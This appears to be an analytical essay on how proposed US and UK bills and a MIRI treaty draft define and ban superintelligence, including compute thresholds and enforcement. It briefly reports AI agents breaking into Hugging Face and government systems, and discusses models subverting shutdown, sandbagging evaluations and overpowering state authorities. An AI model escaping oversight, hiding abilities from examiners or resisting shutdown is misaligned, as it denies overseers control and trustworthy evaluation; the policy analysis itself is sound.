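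Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. He argued that a laboratory that rules them out may be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may still follow because nobody acted. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones already, so extra procedure could leave them too late. He thought that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2 to 5 per cent chance it would be a distributed process. He also suggested a less destructive act, in which thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers would monitor AGI projects everywhere and intervene only against dangerous ones. This would spare the second, equally safe laboratory, but its owners would have to trust the copies' judgement.

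Another participant in the same discussion thought a laboratory's intentions hardly mattered, because an aligned AGI would talk the laboratory out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Rivals could foresee this, so the laboratory's intentions need not affect the race. But this would reassure rivals only if they were confident that the AGI would be aligned with something they could accept, and rivals with that confidence would have had little reason to race.

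History provides some evidence about Critch's fears, but it is hard to interpret. Wei Dai says that MIRI's older plan to build a world-altering "Friendly AI" predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard about the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. A commenter replied that this shows the effect of talking about AGI, which MIRI could have done without planning to build it, and doubted that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a competitor to beat. The reply is persuasive about DeepMind's founding. Critch's worry is about credible plans, and hardly anybody at the time thought MIRI was close to building AGI.

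### A ban that binds its authors

By December 2020 MIRI had concluded that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in *Time* in March 2023, called for a halt to large training runs everywhere, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage, because the technology "can have no true owner". He would have liked to exempt AI trained only for biology, but was ready to drop that exemption if it complicated matters.

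Malo Bourgon (2024) explains in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* why MIRI changed course. Until recently, it had placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than in an international agreement, which faced obvious difficulties. It then lost more of its hope that anybody would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. It also found the public and politicians unexpectedly receptive. The *Time* article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) likewise describes the institute as more hopeful about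 agreements between governments only "relatively speaking".

In giving these two reasons, MIRI does not concede Critch's point that planning a pivotal act is harmful in itself. It changed its mind mainly about engineering and politics. The engineering matters most for the exemption, because a pivotal act needs one group with an AGI it can trust. If nobody can build such an AGI in time, there is no safe enforcer to exempt. The engineering problem also makes it pointless, for now, to ask who should own the AGI, since one that nobody can control is equally dangerous in Washington, in Beijing or at MIRI.

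The treaty keeps some of the older idea's severity. Yudkowsky would have its members destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had never joined, and accept some risk of nuclear war to do it. One of Wei Dai's critics calls an international ban a pivotal act, which is a reasonable use of the term, although Arbital lists a world government that monitors dangerous technology as only a borderline case. The important difference from the older idea is that inspectors and ordinary air forces can enforce a treaty, so its members don't need the kind of AI they are forbidding and can ban it for themselves too.

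MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* prohibits every member from building superintelligence, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five nuclear-weapon states from its ban. The draft treaty does deny AI chips to countries that stay outside it, but any of them could end that restriction by joining. Under a pivotal act, a rival laboratory could do nothing to gain the enforcer's exemption. Because the treaty's ban also applies to the countries enforcing it, the treaty can't define the banned project as somebody else's and has to specify what kind of AI system is banned.

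## Defining the banned thing as AI smarter than humans

The most familiar definition of the superintelligence to be banned is AI that is smarter than humans, but politicians use the word loosely. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In that sense of the word, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters. A criminal law needs a more exact definition, and Sanders and Casar proposed one the same week in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

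### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the example of a narrow model that can design a pathogen, which would arguably meet the second condition without being generally intelligent.

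The permanent ban comes with a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than ten times that many. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

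The department would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of AI experts. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives it the job of monitoring the most capable systems at every stage and supervising the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. The department would also supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", so the sponsors evidently allow that somebody may build one anyway. Abroad, the United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere and use tools such as export controls.

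Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face court-ordered dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Ganglani contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose largest fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. A rich company can treat a fine, but not dissolution, as a cost of doing business.

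The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is S. 5493 in the Senate. Fortune considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, but several current employees of AI companies have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has said that a "skinny bill", aimed only at AI that improves itself, would be a priority in the new Congress.

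Neither definition in the bill mentions control. When he announced it, Sanders spoke of banning "systems that humanity cannot fully control", according to his office, and Casar spoke of banning AI "too powerful to control". But the first definition would also permanently outlaw a machine that beat people at most tasks and obeyed every instruction. The bill therefore uses superior ability as a proxy for being uncontrollable, which is sensible to the extent that people struggle to supervise something that outthinks them. The proxy can also fail to cover some uncontrollable systems, since a system can escape its supervisors without being better than they are at most things. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only to be good at hacking and at coordinating with one another.

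### Which humans

"Human cognitive performance" could mean that of the average adult, a competent professional or the best person in the world. A machine can take decades to get from one of these standards to the next. Chess programs could beat most casual players by the 1970s, but no program won a match against a reigning world champion until 1997. A ban on chess programs that "exceed human performance" could therefore have taken effect in the 1970s or the 1990s, depending on whose performance was the standard.

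A definition that compares AI with the best humans can still be ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This could mean that the AI beats each person at most tasks, or that at most tasks it beats everyone. For example, if there were ten tasks and ten specialists, each the best in the world at one task and ordinary at the other nine, an AI could come second at every task, beaten only by that task's specialist. It would beat any given person at nine or more tasks, but there would be no task at which it beat everyone. The AI would therefore be a superintelligence on the first reading but fall well short on the second. The two readings are likely to lead to different conclusions about systems like late-2026 models, which know something about nearly every subject.

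A definition could also compare AI with large organisations, as Google DeepMind's does. That may be closer to what matters for safety, because a machine that escaped would face governments and companies. But it is harder to test, because an examiner can't give a machine and a ministry the same problem as easily as a machine and a physicist.

A definition would also have to specify what tools the humans may use. An accountant with a 2026 AI model is much harder to outperform than one without a spreadsheet. If people may use the latest AI, the standard rises with every release, and a machine might never exceed it by much. If they are limited to pencil and paper, much ordinary software would count as superhuman.

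### Which tasks, and how many

The wording that Stan reports, "most domains or tasks", can give opposite answers depending on whether one counts domains or tasks. Suppose an official inventory divides thinking into ten domains. Mathematics and programming are easy to divide finely, so they contain 30 tasks each, while the other eight domains contain five each, for a total of 100 tasks. A model that beats people at every task in mathematics and programming, but loses to them in law, medicine and every other domain, exceeds them at 60 of the 100 tasks but in only two of the ten domains. Since the definition says "or", a prosecutor could win by counting tasks. The people who compiled the inventory would in effect decide what the law bans, because they would choose how finely to divide each domain.

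Some definitions require AI to surpass humans in more than a majority of tasks or domains. The encyclopaedia article *Superintelligence ban* refers to surpassing human abilities in "nearly all domains", and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, a public call for a prohibition, refers to essentially all cognitive tasks. These definitions are much less likely to ban a useful system with uneven abilities, but they may also take effect too late. If "nearly all" means 95 per cent, a system that surpasses people at 94 per cent of tasks remains legal, even if those tasks include hacking, persuasion and weapons design.

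| Definition | Compared with | How much better | At what share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary of 3 September | Humans, unspecified | Equal or better | "A broad range" |
| Sanders–Casar bill, as Stan reports it | Humans, unspecified | Better | Most domains or tasks |
| Future of Life Institute | All humans | Better | Most |
| *Superintelligence ban* | Humans, unspecified | Better | Nearly all domains |
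| Hendrycks and colleagues | Humans, unspecified | Far better | Nearly all |
| Google DeepMind | Large organisations | Better | Unspecified |

### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

The sponsors considerably narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. The summary of 3 September defined it as a system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the bill they introduced on 23 September requires the system to exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

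The earlier wording would have banned AGI, which by definition matches people across a broad range of tasks. It might also have banned existing systems. The AI of late 2025 could already solve about half of the tests of adult ability in *A Definition of AGI*, and since those tests are designed to cover all of human cognition, half of them is arguably a broad range. The first definition in the later bill would probably not cover the same systems, because they solve about half of the tests rather than "most", and they reach an adult's level without necessarily exceeding it.

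The sponsors may never have intended the wider ban. In their press release of 3 September, they already described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", without mentioning systems that only match it. The later wording is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, and it makes it easier for Casar to say that he is not against AI as such.

The first definition also leaves a gap, because it would allow a machine that was exactly as good as a competent professional at every task but no better. Its owner could run a million copies day and night, all with the same goals, and together they would be a formidable organisation. A court might close the gap by treating speed as part of performance, so that a machine that writes an ordinary legal brief in one minute outperforms a lawyer who takes two days. But by the same reasoning, a pocket calculator would outperform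 every accountant at arithmetic. The bill's second definition could still cover the million copies if together they were able to disempower humanity.

The 3 September summary also covered any system that somebody "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This clause would stop a developer from training a superintelligence, switching off a few of its abilities and claiming that the result is legal. It would also make developers responsible for what others could do to a model, such as connecting it to better tools or giving it more computing time. Neither Stan nor Roll Call mentions the clause in describing the bill as introduced, and without it a developer who had switched off some abilities would have a better defence.

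### Models that are better and worse than people

All of these definitions are easiest to apply to a machine that overtakes people at most things at once, but the abilities of real systems have risen unevenly. Genewein and colleagues list AI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, a result in advanced mathematics, among its feats. Yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, reports much weaker results from six recent models on tasks drawn from the group's own work. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task.

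OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 65 per cent of the standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

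Whether such a model "exceeds human cognitive performance" depends on which people and which tasks are used for the comparison, and the phrase specifies neither. The model outperforms the best humans at some kinds of mathematics but not at research analysis. It probably outperforms the average adult at both, since few adults could analyse a data centre to 65 per cent of Epoch's standard. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model was a superintelligence.

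Epoch's result comes from one organisation and one kind of office work, so it cannot settle how models compare with people in medicine or law. But it reveals a problem for any regulator who wants to apply the definition using standard tests. Astra and Fable roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare models, but they are 17 points apart on real work. Benchmarks favour short problems with answers that a grader can check quickly, and AI is strongest on these problems. A regulator who relied on benchmarks would tend to declare a system superhuman too early and would treat two models as equals even if their usefulness was quite different.

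More importantly, counting the tasks on which an AI beats humans is a poor guide to danger when its abilities are uneven, because a few great strengths may be enough to make humans lose control. An employer might reject a system as an analyst because one bad section can ruin a report, but the same system is a serious threat if it excels at breaking into computers. The bill seems to account for this, since it does not rely on the overall comparison alone.

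### The precursor clause

According to Reason, the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. No one may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six traits the bill lists. The ban covers deployment inside a company as well as release to the public. The traits include a system's ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

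None of these traits depends on being smarter than a human, so the clause undoes much of the narrowing between 3 and 23 September. Ganglani writes that no AI on the market meets the bill's definition of superintelligence, and that the best language models still fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. Reason complains that the bill would outlaw existing models. The two claims are compatible because Ganglani applies the definition and Reason applies the list of traits. Reason relies on the sponsors' press release introducing the bill, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

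The list is also broad enough to cover systems that few people fear. A program that bluffs at poker deceives humans. A model that helps biologists design vaccines may well give some help to someone designing a virus, because much of the knowledge is the same. A court could read "deceive" and "uplift" (the bill's word for help with weapons) more narrowly, but a developer would have to guess how narrowly.

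### Prison and vague words

The guessing matters because the penalties are criminal. In American constitutional law, a criminal statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes presenting "a serious potential risk" of injury. The Court objected that judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then estimate its risk. "Could lead to" superintelligence could require similar guesswork, since nobody has yet seen a trait lead there. But the Court also said it did not doubt that laws applying a qualitative standard to real conduct are constitutional. The bill's first definition, applied to the measured performance of an actual machine, would therefore be more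 likely to survive a vagueness challenge, as would the six listed traits if a court read them as a complete list.

Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Developers cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so anyone who trains a very large one risks violating the ban by accident. Supporters of the bill would see this as a merit because it gives engineers a strong reason to stop well short of the limit. But cautious engineers would also abandon work that the law permits, and a vaguer limit would lead them to abandon more of it.

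Responding to the charge that the bill would eliminate useful technology, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". This is a good answer for many specialised systems. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any chemist exceeds humans in one domain rather than most, so the ban would not cover it, and neither would the pause if it took less than 10^25 operations to train. The answer is weaker for the large general models that most people now use, because those are more likely to exceed 10^25 operations and to show one of the listed traits.

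Casar objects to letting the industry set its own limits, saying that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a reason to regulate, but it doesn't show that this definition is the right one. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, agrees that action is needed and credits the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously, but he doesn't endorse the ban and prefers "a more measured approach".

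The new department could reduce the vagueness by publishing a list of tasks, with the human score to beat on each. Developers would then know where the line was, but they could train a model to do badly on the listed tasks while keeping the underlying ability. The department could also test only models that already existed, so it would have to run a model to learn whether it was illegal, even if the model was as dangerous as the sponsors fear.

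## Defining the banned thing as AI able to overpower the state

A British bill defines superintelligence by the power it could take from the government, not by comparison with human ability. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the text. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping. Sanders and Casar's American bill includes a similar test, but only as an alternative to its comparison with humans. It also bans AI that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

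### What section 3 covers

Section 3 of ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they do their work. Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

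This definition can be applied without deciding which humans to compare the AI with or how many tasks it must beat them at. It would allow a program that could prove theorems beyond the reach of any mathematician but do nothing else, and would probably ban a system that was mediocre at most things but could take over the army's communications and lock the soldiers out.

The verbs set very different standards, though. Rendering an army ineffective would take enormous power, whereas a burglar circumvents the police just by getting away. The definition's scope therefore depends mostly on the requirement of serious damage to national security. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that AI agents have already breached government systems in Australia and the United States. An agent that did the same in Britain would have circumvented some authority,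 but it would count as a superintelligence only if it could use that ability to do the country serious damage. The draft also leaves unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one.

Some dangerous systems would fall outside section 3. A narrow model that could design a pandemic virus might kill millions of people, but it would do so through disease rather than by controlling the police or the army. The draft deals with such a model elsewhere, as a step towards superintelligence. Passive loss of control, in which people voluntarily hand over decisions, is harder to classify. If ministries gradually gave their work to an AI because it was cheaper, the AI would in a sense "displace" the government, but a court might not regard procurement decisions as damage to national security.

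Because the definition compares an AI with a state, the same model could be a superintelligence in a country with old computers and a small police force, and an ordinary product in a country with better defences. If Britain secured its networks, some systems would no longer count as superintelligence there. Supporters of d/acc might like this, since every improvement in defence would make more AI legal. But a developer could not tell from its own tests whether its model was legal, because that also depends on how well the intelligence services can defend themselves, which they keep secret.

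In his speech to the Commons, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". Section 3 defines the banned AI by what it can do, so it would also cover an obedient machine whose owner could turn it against the state. A machine that obeyed the government is a borderline case, because if ministers could always switch it off, it arguably could not render them ineffective. But the draft gives ministers no general exemption, and its prohibitions bind the Crown as well as private companies.

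### Proving it before the event

Examiners cannot safely test directly whether a system could overpower a state. They can test for abilities it would need, such as breaking into a well-defended network or earning money without help, and then judge whether those abilities together would be enough. These tests are most informative when a model fails them, because a model that cannot keep a small online business going for a month is very unlikely to be able to take over a country. Once a model passes, examiners have to rely on much less certain evidence about whether its goals are benign and whether its safeguards would hold.

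Suppose a developer claims that its latest model poses a low risk of catastrophe, and an outside evaluator agrees, mainly because the model failed several of these tests. The evaluator has little confidence in the developer's safeguards and is not sure the tests would reveal a greater danger.

The developer's claim is about the risk of catastrophe, which depends on both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do, while section 3 concerns only what it can do. The evaluator's main reason for agreeing with the developer is about what the model can do, so it also suggests that the model is not a superintelligence under the British definition. But the evaluator's conclusion is only a best guess, and a criminal jury has to be sure. If a later model were close to the legal threshold, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that it could overpower the state, and its developer would struggle just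 as much to prove the opposite.

A finding that a model is not capable enough to overpower the state also has to be made again for every stronger model. The test becomes less trustworthy as the stakes rise, because a system able to deceive the intelligence services could presumably also deceive an examiner by doing badly on purpose.

The draft includes some precautions against rigged tests. Inspectors could operate a company's AI themselves and forbid the company to watch or record the evaluation, except where they needed its technical help. This would make it harder for the company to coach its model for the test, but would not stop the model from hiding its abilities. The British government currently has no comparable powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, lists the lack of statutory access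 to models and of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation.

### Three kinds of precursor

Most of the draft deals with precursors, which bring superintelligence closer and are easier to observe. It treats each kind differently.

| Precursor | What the minister must list | What the draft does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Monitors the suppliers |
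| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring money, high-risk technology | Requires developers to avoid improving them |
| Research aims ("accelerants") | Automated AI research | Prohibits them |

A resource has to be measurable and essential to building superintelligence. The draft allows anyone to own or use computing power and sets no numerical limit. The Home Secretary would designate the important suppliers, who would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, what for. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it suspected of breaking the ban.

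An AI could combine the four skills to take over. A system with the cyberattack skill can gain unauthorised access to computers. One with the financial skill can obtain enough money or credit to buy infrastructure or hire people. The virus-designing model has the technology skill, which covers designing, making or procuring weapons and other technologies that seriously threaten the public. The manipulation skill covers persuading people to do things that foreseeably cause serious harm. The drafters limited this skill to protect free speech, so a chatbot does not show it merely by talking someone into an extreme opinion.

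The minister would have to prescribe precautions against any "material" improvement in these skills, meaning one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding the skills during training. They would also have to watch for other abilities that carry over into these skills, which could be very demanding. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, as with the AI that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. A strict minister could therefore hold back general progress in programming under this rule. The draft requires the precautions to be proportionate and no wider than the threats they address, but it leaves the minister to decide which precautions meet that requirement.

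The third kind of precursor is a research aim. The draft bans automated AI research outright because success would make superintelligence significantly more likely. The ban covers generating training data, testing models and designing AI chips, as well as choosing what to study.

### "Independently" and "material autonomy"

All four skills count only if the system can exercise them independently. Under the draft's test, a system acts independently when any human involvement falls short of meaningful direction, such as when it is nominal or limited to providing resources or carrying out the system's instructions. A model would be acting independently if it chose a target, found a way in and wrote the attack while an employee rented the servers it asked for, but not if a criminal planned the attack and used the model to write parts of the code. The test covers any model that *could* manage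 without direction, so a company could not escape the rule by always keeping a person in charge of a model that did not need one.

Automated research has a different test. A system acts with "material autonomy" if it sets or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A laboratory would therefore stay within the law if a scientist approved an experiment that its AI had proposed, even if the AI then wrote all the code and ran everything itself.

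The skills test doesn't count a "nominal or perfunctory" human, but the research test has no such wording. An engineer who approved the AI's plans without reading them would seem to satisfy the research test. A court might require meaningful approval, but because the two tests are side by side in the draft, a defence lawyer could argue that the drafters left the words out on purpose.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

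The draft makes it a crime to develop superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, and also to "facilitate" its development. The intentional offence includes any activity designed to materially improve one of the four skills. A security company, for example, might train a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, in order to repair the weaknesses it finds. The model would have the skill of gaining unauthorised access whatever the company used it for, and the draft expressly rules out good intentions as a defence. The company could face the same charge as someone trying to build a superintelligence.

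Recklessness requires a substantial risk that the developer was building superintelligence or helping to bring it about. The developer must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. A substantial risk would normally be the hardest element to prove, but under the draft, the court presumes one if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. The draft is unclear about whether the developer may rebut this presumption.

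If a laboratory trained a general model to be a better programmer and found afterwards that it had also become much better at breaking into networks unaided, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. The laboratory could still argue that a reasonable developer would have gone ahead, and could point to precautions beyond those the law required. The draft counts only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence, so the laboratory would get no credit for those meant to contain one. If the laboratory had also skipped a prescribed precaution connected with the risk, the court would treat it as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary.

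The prosecutor would not have to show that the model could overpower anybody. This makes the law workable, because experts can measure an improvement in hacking far more easily than they can predict a coup. It also means that section 3 would seldom decide a case. Although the law is aimed at machines that can defeat the state, a developer could go to prison for improving a model at one of four skills, even if the model was many years from being a threat to local police.

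An individual could be imprisoned for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under the American bill. A company would be fined, whereas the American bill would dissolve it. The fine could be up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same formula as in Britain's Online Safety Act. A company with a turnover of £100 billion could be fined up to £10 billion, plus up to about £14 million for each day it continued the offence. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and order their destruction unless investigators needed them. The same penalties would apply to intentional work on automated AI research.

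This applies only to work in the United Kingdom, so an American company that trained its models entirely at home would not be covered. A project run by Google DeepMind from its London headquarters might be covered even if the chips were in the United States, because only a substantial part of the technical or organisational work has to take place in Britain. To cover work elsewhere, the draft requires the government to seek an international ban.

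### The bill in Parliament

ControlAI published its draft the day before Sobel introduced his bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), but it is hard to say how closely the bill follows the draft. The definition that Pinsent Masons attributes to the bill differs from section 3 of the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The wording Stan quotes for the bill's purpose matches the opening of the draft. Parliament dropped "Security" from the title and lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill.

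These similarities are weaker evidence than they seem. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that follows parliamentary business, a bill at this stage has a title and a summary but may not have a full text. Pinsent Masons may therefore have been quoting the campaign's draft. A final version would have to differ from that draft, which contains mistakes. For example, the section setting fines for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to the wrong subsection, so as printed it attaches no penalty to that offence.

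MPs were due to debate the bill's principles at its second reading on Friday 13 November 2026, but they seem not to have reached it. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth among more than two dozen bills, and the Commons normally gets through only the first few before it rises in the afternoon. Six days later, Davies said that Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was about to open the Commons chamber's first debate on regulating advanced AI. Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence", a phrase that reintroduces the idea of lost control, which section 3 leaves out.

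The bill had little chance without the government's support, which ministers refused from the start. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel introduced the bill that ministers were, however, considering narrower measures against national security risks. The government has published little detailed criticism of the bill, but its other statements suggest why it prefers a different approach. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the previous government in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence, though people had to take the possibility seriously, and that existing rules covered AI. Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the chair of the business committee in September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions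 under consideration".

In October, Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and stronger government cyber defences that would use the most advanced AI. Narayan argued that the state needs its own expertise because it cannot rely solely on companies to assess the risks, and pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists. These preparations are sensible for systems that the authorities can still contain, but they do not address Sobel's argument, which is about systems beyond the authorities' control.

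Andy Burnham, the prime minister, went somewhat further on 30 November, when he told MPs that the day should mark the start of a new conversation about AI. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which Burnham read from a letter the Institute had sent him the day before. In it, the Institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go. That practice is close to what the draft bill would criminalise, and how close depends on how much the engineers still decide for themselves.

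### The kill switch

Sobel and ControlAI have also tried a smaller measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister, as a last resort, order data centres in the United Kingdom to shut down during an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties support it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

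This definition comes closer than section 3 to describing a machine that no one can control, because it covers only systems able to escape oversight. A machine that obeyed its owner and could not escape oversight would fall outside the definition, even if the owner could use it to bring down the government. The requirement about international stability narrows the definition further, and a court would find that requirement hard to apply because experts disagree about how stable the world is without AI.

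An order to close British data centres would not stop copies running abroad. It would also come too late for a system that already met the definition in section 3, since a machine able to render the government ineffective could probably get around a minister's order. The switch is most useful against weaker systems. The draft bill's own emergency power allows for this by letting a minister halt work as soon as one of the four skills was *approaching* a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each order could last up to six months, and the minister could renew it after explaining why to Parliament.

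## Defining the banned thing by computing power

The British draft provides for monitoring computing power but sets no limit on it. Several drafts of an international treaty forbid anyone to train a model using more than a certain number of operations, regardless of what the finished model can do.

### Why drafters count operations

MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they explain in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that abilities show only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model. Developers, or an inspector who has seen their plan, can calculate the number of operations (FLOP) before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and then by six. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion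 parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The sum would be of little use if developers could easily hide their chips, but this is not easy because very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, which they could not do with software because anyone can copy it and send it abroad at almost no cost.

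The number of operations used to train a model is also a rough guide to its ability, since models trained with more compute are usually more capable. But a smaller training run with better data and algorithms can produce a stronger model.

### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed of these drafts in November 2025. Article I forbids superintelligence. It also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive performance so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot test for that, so the draft relies on a presumption about anyone who exceeds its limits without permission.

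The limits on training depend on the size of the run. Anybody may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must first hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the number of operations. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Above 10^24, the draft prohibits training, but the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

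A separate limit of 10^23 applies to post-training, the further training developers give a model after its main run, for example to improve its reasoning. Any new training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so people could keep using the models of 2025 but could not improve them very much.

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Members would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. Inspectors would watch with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it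 honestly. The owner would have to switch off the chips if inspectors could not tell what they were doing.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council on which each has a veto. If either suspected a hidden site, the council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Penalties would start with sanctions. As a last resort, members would be allowed to sabotage or bomb a data centre to stop someone from building superintelligence, even in a country that hadn't joined. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, which would make leaving much less attractive to a government that hoped to race ahead.

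### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so suppose they work at 40 per cent of full speed. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that rate, someone with an unmonitored cluster could cross the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to cross the upper threshold of 10^24.

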